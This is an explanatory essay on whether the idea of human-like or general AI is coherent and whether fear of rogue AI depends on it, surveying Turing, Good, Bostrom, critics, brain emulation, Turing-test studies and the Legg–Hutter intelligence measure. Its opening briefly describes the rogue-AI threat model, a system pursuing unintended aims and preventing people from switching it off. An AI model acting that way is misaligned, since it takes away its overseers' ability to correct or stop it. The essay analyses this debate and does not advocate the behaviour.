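# Human-like artificial intelligence: whether the idea is coherent, and whether the fear of rogue AI depends on it

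## The charge that the fear of rogue AI rests on a confused idea

A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence system that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend, and that people cannot readily stop or correct. In the usual scenario, engineers build a system that outperforms people at planning, invention and persuasion. Its aims differ from the ones they meant to give it, and by the time anyone notices, it can prevent people from switching it off. This scenario developed from the work of the statistician I. J. Good in the 1960s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined it at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he also defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger since the early 2000s, thinks it is the likely result of building such machines with methods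 similar to today's.

Many critics think rogue AI is improbable or remote. A smaller group makes a more basic complaint, that there is no definite thing to be afraid of. In their view, people who describe a rogue AI imagine a powerful machine that has far more of what human minds have, but never say what that is. This complaint contains two separate arguments.

The definition argument:

1. The feared scenario requires a human-like general intelligence.
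2. That notion is ill-defined.
3. So the fear has no definite object.

The ingredient argument:

1. The feared scenario requires general intelligence to be an ingredient that someone can add to powerful machinery.
2. General intelligence is no such ingredient.
3. So the scenario cannot arise in the way people imagine it.

Either objection could succeed without the other. Something can be an ingredient without having a definition, as yeast was for the bakers who added it to dough for thousands of years without knowing what it was. The idea of a good reputation is clear enough, but nobody can install one.

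If either argument works, it needs no estimate of probabilities, which makes the charge so strong. It would also mean that much effort is being wasted. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the technology writer Venkatesh Rao compares worried researchers to sailors who pack spells against the dragons on old maps when the real dangers are storms and sharks. Rao holds that "general intelligence" and related terms mean nothing definite unless they describe something that has experiences. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. The economist Robin Hanson objects that intelligence is only a name for being good at many mental tasks through many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, criticizes the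 idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do. The subtitle of Mueller's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls it an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance.

Critics who make this charge can still think AI is dangerous. Rao expects killer drones, misread X-rays and ruinous trading algorithms, and treats them all as ordinary engineering risks. The dispute is over whether AI also poses a special danger beyond these.

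### From Turing's test to superintelligence

People have doubted the field's vocabulary since it began. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked whether machines can think, but declined to define "machine" or "think" by common usage because that would turn the question into an opinion poll. He replaced the question with a test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before.

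Turing thought the original question, "Can machines think?", was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He still predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a store of around a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes, would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly. So one can stop using the word "think" and still predict a good deal about what machines will do.

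Turing saw that his test is biased toward humans. A machine might fail because it does something that should be called thinking but is very unlike what a person does. He answered that this need not trouble us if some machine passes anyway. So failing is very little evidence that a machine does not think, even though passing is good evidence that it does.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. This definition compares the machine with people but doesn't require it to imitate them. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and said the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people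 need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much of the fear of rogue AI is the fear that this condition won't be met. Good was hopeful, though, and began the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Yudkowsky later opened *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's passage on the intelligence explosion.

The view these critics attack is easy to find in Good's work. Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the "latent intelligence" of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times as much, and one with the baby Newton's would cost a small percentage more than that. This treats intelligence as a single quantity. In 1965, Good also guessed that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine in their own image, out of vast artificial neural circuitry.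 But that forecast was about the first machine. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine concerns only what it can do, and he declined to guess what principles later machines would run on.

The term AGI has a similar history. Its earliest known use is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for people in essentially any industrial or military operation. They did not have to copy the brain or be conscious. The term's wider use had a separate origin. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel recalls asking friends in about 2002 for a book title less provocative than "Real AI". The researcher Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel liked that it echoed the general factor,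 or g, the statistical dimension psychologists use to summarise the positive correlations among people's scores on different tests. He also conceded that "general" was problematic, because every real system will be better at some problems than at others.

Bostrom's superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains of interest. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. As in Good's and Gubrud's definitions, humans are the standard of comparison, and Bostrom's definition leaves open how the machine works and whether it feels anything. This is a problem for the definition argument, which starts from the premise that the scenario requires something human-*like*. A critic can answer that the likeness comes back in later, when the people telling the story give the machine motives, but the premise would still need support.

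### How engineers build a current system

The systems now at issue mostly have a large language model at their core. This is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetical operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, engineers run enormous quantities of text through the network, cut into short pieces called tokens, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a passage of tokens x₁ to x_T, the training program computes a loss:

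L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

The loss is small when the network gives high probability to the tokens that come next. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning help with prediction, and the network acquires some of each.

A pretrained model only continues text. Engineers make it useful by training it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers, and mathematical and programming tasks whose results a computer can check. They then add a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and the ability to act. When the model's output contains a request to run a program, the harness runs the program and returns the result to the model as new text, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. One speaker at the World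 Science Festival described the harness as loops, conditionals and Python interpreters, and said such additions had contributed more to recent progress than scaling, which means increasing a model's size, training data and computing power.

As of December 2026, the strongest of these systems, working alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Their abilities are also uneven in unfamiliar ways. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes the expected pattern as superhuman ability in some domains and subhuman ability in others, with errors few people would make.

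This recipe both supports and weakens the ingredient argument. Engineers never install a general-intelligence component; pretraining adjusts all the parameters together, and nobody can yet fully explain what happens inside the finished network. (Turing wanted the word "machine" to cover devices whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked because they had used a largely experimental method, a description that fits these networks rather well.) On the other hand, a company that already has a harness connected to its email, code and bank account can replace the model with a better one, which from the outside looks a good deal like adding intelligence to machinery.

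### Five defects an idea can have

"Ill-defined" covers several different faults, and they do very different amounts of damage.

The most serious confusion an idea can contain is a contradiction. Nobody needs to fear a round square, because nothing could be one. To show that the idea of a rogue AI is confused in this way, a critic would have to derive a contradiction from it. Kelly comes closest, by appealing to the engineering maxim that one cannot optimise every dimension at once, so no do-everything mind can match specialised ones at their own jobs. Even if the maxim is true, it doesn't rule out a machine that beats people at everything, unless people are already at the limit of what is possible. Kelly asks how we know that they aren't, and in chess, at least, we know because machines have surpassed them.

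Vagueness is a much milder problem. Some men are bald even though no exact number of hairs separates them from the rest. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point about generality in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play only chess. A variant of the later program AlphaGo could master both Go and chess, so it was more general, though it still could not go to the shop for milk. They admit that they cannot quantify "more general" and that no mature formal theory exists. This gap matters to anyone writing a law or contract that takes effect when AGI arrives, but it matters less to whether a system far past the threshold would be dangerous.

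A word can also be ambiguous, as "bank" is between the riverside and the lender. Each meaning may be definite, and the solution is to say which one is meant. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, in the same supplement, grants that people mean many different things by "general intelligence". An argument goes wrong when it changes a word's meaning halfway through. Rao accuses people who worry about rogue AI of doing this when they apply "intention" first to a thermostat, where the word is harmless and clear, and then to an inscrutable, god-like machine, as if it were just as clear there. This mistake is worth watching for, and the only way to find it is to check each premise.

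Other notions, such as "best city", depend on arbitrary weights. Suppose a seaside town scores 9 for climate and 4 for jobs, and an industrial town scores 5 and 7. With equal weights the seaside town wins, 6.5 to 6. If jobs get 70 per cent of the weight, the industrial town wins, 6.4 to 5.5. Kelly objects to "smarter than humans" on these grounds, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* likewise holds that general intelligence "defies nonarbitrary reduction to a single linear quantity". The point is sound, but if one town scores higher on every count, it wins whatever the weights (so long as none is negative). Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a looser version of this in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*. They grant that if one sibling composes better and the other writes better novels, there may be no answer to who is smarter. But if one is better at two thousand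 things and the other at one, they argue, insisting that the two are level starts to look silly. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers "virtually all domains", comes close to the case where weights stop mattering, while today's uneven systems are further from it.

Finally, an idea can be clear and consistent but empty, meaning that nothing it describes exists. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that combustible things supposedly gave off. The idea was coherent, and it took experiments to show that no such substance exists. Kelly's claim that human minds are not general-purpose either is a charge of emptiness, and only evidence about people, animals and machines can settle it.

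Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* that someone caught in a forest fire burns whether or not they understand the chemistry, as people did when they explained fire by phlogiston. They use "intelligence" as a label for what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it. They argue that we need some label for the observed difference between humans, who have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in thirty years, and chimpanzees, who have won none.

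It is a good reply, but I would not call it complete on its own. We can't yet point at a superintelligence as we can at a forest fire, so we have to rely on a description, and a bad enough description would pick out nothing. The defenders need a description in terms of abilities that is definite enough for us to know what to look for, even if some borderline cases are unclear.

### Two senses of "emergent"

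Both sides call general intelligence "emergent", but they do not always mean the same thing by it. In the older sense, an emergent property arises from many parts together and belongs to the whole rather than to any one part. A traffic jam is a standard example, because it consists only of cars but can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards.

AI researchers often use "emergent" in another sense, for an ability that is absent in smaller models and appears suddenly in larger ones. Whether an ability seems to appear suddenly can depend on how it is scored. Suppose a model gets credit for an answer only if all ten digits are right, and its chance of getting each digit right is independent of the others. If that chance is 50 per cent, it gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand tries. At 90 per cent it succeeds about 35 per cent of the time, and at 99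 per cent about 90 per cent of the time. Steady improvement on individual digits looks like a sudden leap when only whole answers are scored. So an ability can be emergent in the older sense and still improve smoothly, and evidence against sudden leaps is not evidence that the ability sits in a separable part.

The ingredient argument relies on the older sense. If general intelligence is a property of a whole system, as a traffic jam is a property of a road full of cars, then nobody can add it as a separate part, and critics are right to mock stories in which somebody does. But people could still produce it by assembling the parts of such a system, just as they cause traffic jams by putting enough cars on a road.

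## Five things "human-like" can mean

The definition argument begins from the premise that the feared scenario requires a human-like general intelligence. "Human-like" can refer to at least five kinds of resemblance:

- Level: the machine does a given task as well as people do, by whatever method.
- Ability profile: it is good at the things people are good at and bad at the things they are bad at.
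- Mechanism: it gets its results through the same kind of internal process as a human brain.
- Motives: it wants what people want, such as food, company, status or to go on living.
- Experience: it feels things, so that there is something it is like to be that machine.

Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) complain in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* that AI researchers conflate several of these meanings. People often define human intelligence as whatever most humans have, but seldom decide how much of human psychology, including motivation and emotion, a machine would also need. The complaint is fair, but it mostly shows that "human-like" is ambiguous.

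Some ordinary examples show how far the five can come apart.

| | Level | Profile | Mechanism | Motives | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Far above people, at arithmetic | No | No | None | None |
| Chess program | Far above people, at chess | No | No | None, unless winning counts | Almost certainly none |
| Octopus | Below people at most human tasks | No | Partly | Partly | Probably some |
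| Person with savant abilities | Far above most people at one skill, often below at others | Unusual | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Current language model | Above people at many tasks, below at some | No | Mostly no | Disputed | Disputed |

An octopus has neurons, as we do, but most of them are in its arms. It also has to find food, avoid predators and mate, so its motives are partly recognisable. A calendrical savant is a person who can name the day of the week for any date across decades or even centuries, often while having a cognitive or developmental disability. (People most often apply the word "savant" to autistic people, many of whom object to it.) Such a person has a human brain, human wishes and human feelings, but a profile of abilities that few other humans share, so even a human can fail to be human-like in one of the five senses.

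Language models write fluently about hopes and fears because they learned from the writing of people who had them, so those sentences are poor evidence that the models have motives or experiences. The models also work less like brains than the name "neural network" suggests. Dietrich and colleagues point out that artificial neurons derive from a simplified 1943 model, and that there is no convincing evidence that brains learn by backpropagation, the procedure that determines which way to adjust each parameter during training.

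The table has no example of a human profile without a human level. A person whose brain ran ten times faster would come close, because they would have roughly the usual strengths and weaknesses but produce far more. Human motives without experience are harder to illustrate, because philosophers disagree about whether something that feels nothing can want anything.

### A working copy of a brain

Whole brain emulation is the best candidate for something artificial that would be human-like in all five senses at once. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic idea as scanning a particular brain in detail, then building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

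They distinguish emulation from simulation. Suppose a system has a state x(t) at time t, receives inputs I and produces outputs O. One rule, f, determines its next state, and another, g, determines its output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states. A simulation of your aunt would answer as she does, and an emulation would also arrive at its answers the way she does. Brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow, so no copy could track the original forever. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that an emulation behave as one would expect the original to if it had met the same noise.

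The idea of a human-like general intelligence in software is therefore coherent. If the copy worked, it would have a human level, profile, mechanism and motives because the person it copied had them. Whether it would have experiences is less certain. Sandberg and Bostrom reserve the term "mind emulation" for a brain emulation good enough to produce the felt effects of a mind, which allows for a brain emulation that feels nothing.

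The engineers would not need a definition of intelligence either. They would need a database of the brain's parts and connections, plus the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. Sandberg and Bostrom note that the engineers could have all this without any insight into how the parts produce intelligence or consciousness.

The idea of emulation assumes that a computer can compute whatever a brain does, and a critic may object to that. If the assumption is false, the idea describes nothing real, but it is still clear, as the idea of phlogiston is.

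In practice, emulation of a human brain is a long way off. Models of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, now reproduce specific behaviours, according to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* (2025), while simulations approaching the scale of a human brain rely on simplified biophysics. A companion summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware or algorithms. It puts the cost of mapping a brain's wiring at about $16,000 per neuron in 1986, falling toward $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $86 billion. Emulation shows that the idea of human-like AI is coherent, but it doesn't tell us much about the systems that AI companies now sell, which are not copies of anybody's brain.

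### A machine that looks up its answers

An emulation copies a brain's mechanism and so reproduces its behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that behaves like a human but works nothing like a brain.

A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, though enormous. Block supposes that a large team of programmers lists all the conversations in which one party's replies make sense. To keep the replies convincing, they might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They record the list on tape and give it to a simple machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second line. After the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines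 and types a fourth line from one of them.

Block's imagined machine would talk as sensibly as a person for an hour, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because programmers thought of all its replies in advance. He compares it with someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that the person relaying the moves can play chess.

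The trick extends beyond conversation. If a robot's senses can deliver only finitely many distinguishable signals in a given time, programmers could in principle list a suitable response to every sequence of them. Such a robot would match people in level and profile but share none of their mechanism.

Block allows that a mind can be intelligent without working the way human minds do. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work quite differently from ours. Calling them unintelligent, he says, would be "crude human chauvinism". He thinks the look-up machine lacks a certain richness of processing, perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem solving, though he admits that he cannot say exactly what this richness is.

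The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows it to be unintelligent. That dispute is about what intelligence is. Even if Ben-Yami is right, two things can give the same answers in an hour's conversation and work in quite different ways.

Suppose the judge has just 10,000 sentences to choose from at each turn and speaks thirty times. That makes 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of remarks, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nobody could store a list of them all, in a language model's parameters or anywhere else. So when a real machine converses well on whatever a stranger brings up, we can be confident that it is not looking up whole conversations. But we cannot infer that it works like a brain, because there are many other ways it might work.

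### Familiar and strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it thinks like us, and strange to the degree that it doesn't. It is outwardly familiar if it acts like us on tasks that take intelligence, and inwardly familiar if the same mechanisms as ours produce those actions. Block's machine is outwardly familiar and inwardly very strange.

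Inward familiarity, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe it, depends on many things, including the form of a mind's basic processing, its speed, its shortcuts, how much of it runs in parallel and how it checks for errors. It also depends on what the mind picks up from its culture, such as habits and skills. On their account, dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and AI systems are stranger than either. Octopuses evolved, as we did, and have bodies to feed, whereas AI systems have neither that history nor those needs, and their goals are imposed by their makers.

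Image classifiers, programs that label photographs, are an example of strangeness. They give the same labels as people across a huge range of conditions, but researchers can make them mislabel a picture by altering it in ways people cannot see. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 showed that the programs were responding consistently to features of the data that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer this explanation to that of critics who concluded that the programs understand nothing. They compare the case to flight, which evolved separately in several lineages, with different wings that do the same job but fail in different conditions.

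People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, but nobody treats these as proof that we lack general intelligence, however silly our mistakes might look to a creature that didn't share them. If a person mistook a strawberry for a toy poodle, we would suspect that much else was wrong, because such failures tend to go together in people, but they may not in a strange system. The same caution applies to successes. We can infer something about a person's other abilities from a high IQ score, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that we can draw the same inference about a machine.

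"Thinks like us" also depends on who "we" are. To a typical member of a rich, industrialised Western society, a hunter-gatherer's intelligence is less familiar than a next-door neighbour's. To a neurotypical student, a calendrical savant's intelligence is less familiar than a dormmate's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel want people to choose the comparison group deliberately and to remember that familiar does not mean better. The choice matters just as much when "human-like" refers to level of ability. A chess program at "human level" might match a beginner, a good club player or the world champion.

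Familiarity depends on who is judging, but the term is still meaningful, just as "nearby" is once we know where the speaker is standing.

### Passing people without ever matching them

In many forecasts, AI reaches human level and then surpasses it. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, separates two ideas that these forecasts combine. In the looser sense, a general intelligence integrates material across subjects and senses and responds flexibly to new situations. Dogs and octopuses qualify, and Schneider thinks today's chatbots do too. A "strict AGI" must behave indistinguishably from a normal human on cognitive tasks. This definition requires a human level and profile of ability but allows any mechanism.

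Schneider calls current chatbots "savant systems", because they combine extreme abilities with serious deficits. They can write ten pages in seconds and draw on much of the internet. They also invent facts, agree too readily with their users and sometimes behave erratically, in ways most adults do not. Repairing every one of these faults would still not produce a strict AGI, because the designers would also have to "dumb down" the machine's strengths, and they have no reason to do that just to satisfy a definition. (*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses "savant" for any computing system far above people in only one or a few domains, so there a pocket calculator is a savant too.)

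Suppose, for example, that an ordinary person scores 50 on each of four tests: arithmetic, recall, planning and judging other people's moods. A machine starts with 100, 60, 10 and 10, and improves over some years to 100, 100, 60 and 60. It began below the person on two tests and ended above them on all four, but it never had the human profile of four 50s, because its arithmetic score was 100 throughout.

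The machine's average rose from 45 to 80 and passed the human average on the way, though when it did so depends on how one weights the tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to mountaineering, where every climber who reaches the summit has passed the three-quarters mark, but not necessarily by the same path. They also deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarters mark.

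They also predict that savant-like systems are much more likely than an all-round superintelligence. They expect people to remain better at some things as long as machines have a different architecture from ours. This is less convincing, because a different architecture is a good reason to expect a different profile of abilities, but not to expect that some of those abilities will stay below human level. In the example above, the machine's final scores are still uneven, but all are above 50.

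Schneider therefore warns that people who watch for a machine that matches us may overlook one that is already overtaking us by another route. This is awkward for the definition argument, because a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would not need a human profile at any stage of its development.

### What the Turing test now measures

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) tested several AI systems with a version of Turing's game. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each round, a judge spent up to five minutes messaging a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, then said which was the person. Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as the judge, and the analysis covers 1,023 rounds.

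The researchers told some models to convince the judge that they were human and gave them some background information. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. The percentages below show how often judges picked the machine as the human.

| | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
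|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

In a later experiment, 205 online participants played 396 games of fifteen minutes each. GPT-5 with the persona won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. In earlier three-party tests with older models, participants had identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

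These results count as passes by the usual standard, which is that judges do no better than chance at identifying the human. But a perfect imitation of a typical participant would be picked as the human in half its games, and GPT-4.5 was picked in nearly three-quarters. Jones and Bergen explain this by saying that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human or clashes with their idea of an AI. For example, some judges chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude to be a machine.

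The judges' questions support that reading. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and probed opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in half of them. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. One of the most reliable reasons for a verdict was that a witness did not know something. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a person would. Schneider thought nobody would bother to dumb models down like this, but here it was worth doing because the only goal was to pass as human.

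So the experiments measure only a small part of the profile sense, namely how human a model's conversational style seems to strangers over a few minutes. They do not measure general ability, since GPT-4.5's success rate doubled when the same model was given a persona. For the reason Block gave, they also cannot establish what mechanism produces the conversation. Nor do they show that the model has human-like motives, because the character's interests came from the instructions. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective that judges asked, probably because the models had trained on so much writing about those experiences.

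### Targets and comparisons

An engineer can aim at a human-like machine only if there is some way to tell whether the attempt has succeeded. Level can be tested once somebody names the tasks and the people to compare against. For example, a company could try to build a system that translates contracts as accurately as a certified translator, then check whether it does. Mechanism can also be a target, for people who want to emulate a brain. For language models it is only a comparison, because their designers are trying to get good results, not to copy neurons.

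A human profile is worth aiming for when the goal is imitation, as in the Turing test. A general-purpose machine would have to give up useful abilities to match it, so in that case the profile mainly helps describe how the machine differs from us.

Whether human-like motives are a good target depends on how many of them are copied. Dietrich and colleagues would like AI systems to be team players that recognise when they cannot solve a problem alone and ask for help, and engineers can at least test for that behaviour. The same group thinks that copying all of human psychology would be immoral, because such a machine could suffer and would probably fear death. Experience is the least usable target of the five, because there is no agreed test for it and engineers who built a machine that feels would have no reliable way of knowing that they had.

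## Measuring general intelligence without a human yardstick

The best-known definitions of very capable machines, from Good's to Bostrom's, compare them with people. A critic can fairly ask whether "general" means anything without that comparison. If it doesn't, "general intelligence" may be only another name for human intelligence, and the first premise of the definition argument becomes more plausible. Several researchers have tried to define general intelligence without mentioning any species.

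### A score over every computable environment

The best-known attempt is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg, who had earlier suggested the name "Artificial General Intelligence", and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and looked for common features. Most definitions described an individual who succeeds at something in surroundings they don't fully know. Legg and Hutter condensed this into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they then expressed mathematically.

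In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent learns its goal from the rewards, much as a dog that can't understand a verbal explanation learns from treats what its trainer wants.

In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and gets a reward when it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

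An agent's score is its expected reward in every possible environment, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
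- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about one in a million.
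- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights have to differ because infinitely many environments can't all have an equal share. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers, but gives 58 next. 58 would be wrong on an IQ test, and agents that expect 10 will do better on average under the Legg–Hutter measure.

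The measure ranks some familiar machines sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and it is useless in nearly all the others. A crude program that just records which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. AIXI scores highest. It is an imaginary agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and always picks the action with the greatest expected reward. Nobody could build AIXI, because no program can work out K for every environment.

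Legg and Hutter do not know how highly people would score on their measure. They suggest that we might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses. The score also does not depend on a system's mechanism, so Block's look-up machine would earn a high one if its tables were big enough. Legg and Hutter readily accept this because they care only about how well a system works.

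Nobody can calculate the score exactly, so any practical test has to approximate it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes one attempt. But a definition can be exact even if nobody can fully check whether something meets it. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, although any finite set of tests might miss a regularity.

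### The choice of reference machine

The weak point is K, because the length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in, and so on the choice of reference machine. Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs with a translator program, so changing the machine alters K by at most the length of the translator. That change hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a very long file, but it can matter a great deal when K appears in an exponent.

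Suppose that only two environments exist, a maze and a garden. On one reference machine, the maze takes 3 bits to describe and the garden takes 10. On another, the maze takes 10 and the garden takes 3. One agent has an expected reward of 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the garden, and a second agent has the reverse. The first agent scores about 0.113 on the first machine and the second agent about 0.013, but on the second machine their scores are swapped. A 7-bit difference in description length is enough to reverse the ranking. With a translator between machines that is 100 bits long, the weight of an environment could change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

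Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the effect can be severe. It describes an environment in which the agent's first move determines every later reward. One move leads to "heaven", where the reward is always 1, and any other leads to "hell", where it is always 0. Under a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight, an agent that happens to open with the right move scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, however clever it is.

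Leike and Hutter proved that for any behaviour a computer could carry out, including doing nothing, some choice of weights gives it very nearly the highest possible score. AIXI itself can score close to the bottom. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

One can object that these weights are perverse, and Leike and Hutter agree that the reference machines behind them are unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. We could require that a short program be able to translate the machine's programs into those of a trusted machine, but someone would still have to choose the trusted machine.

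This is the problem of arbitrary weights again, in a refined form. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect any attempt of this kind to fail because of it. They argue that if one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another model, about as plausible, will always give a very different figure.

The defect is real, but it doesn't make the measure meaningless. Everest is the highest mountain above sea level, while the summit of Chimborazo in Ecuador is the farthest from the centre of the Earth. The ranking depends on where one measures from, but it is definite once that is specified. The Legg–Hutter score is likewise definite once a reference point is chosen, though it can't provide the one true ranking of minds.

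### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to undermine every measure of general ability, whatever its weights. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known versions in the 1990s. Roughly, they proved that all methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem counts equally.

For example, suppose each day is either wet or dry, and a forecaster sees three days of weather and predicts the fourth. There are sixteen possible four-day records. Each three-day start, such as wet, wet, dry, begins two of them, one ending wet and one ending dry, so any prediction from that start is right for one record and wrong for the other. Every forecasting rule is therefore right for eight of the sixteen records, including rules that ignore the first three days.

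If that were the right way to average, no system could be more general than any other. But the proof assumes that all sixteen records are equally likely, which is a very strange thing to believe about weather. On this assumption, the past would never be evidence about the future. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that a thousand years of blue skies would then give us no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow rather than a green one.

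If a file is a uniformly random string of bits, the chance that any program at least three bytes shorter could reproduce it is at most about one in eight million. Yet compression often halves the size of ordinary text files, so a uniform draw over all possible files would practically never produce a page of English, a photograph or a weather record. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the learning problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks have built-in biases that suit it.

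Legg and Hutter respond to the objection by saying that their weights aren't uniform, so the theorems don't apply. A sceptic may feel that they have replaced one assumption with another. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects their use of Occam's razor to set the weights.

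The complaint about the exact weights is fair, but the answer to the no-free-lunch objection requires only the assumption that the actual world is not a uniform draw from all possible worlds, which anybody who expects the sun to rise tomorrow already accepts.

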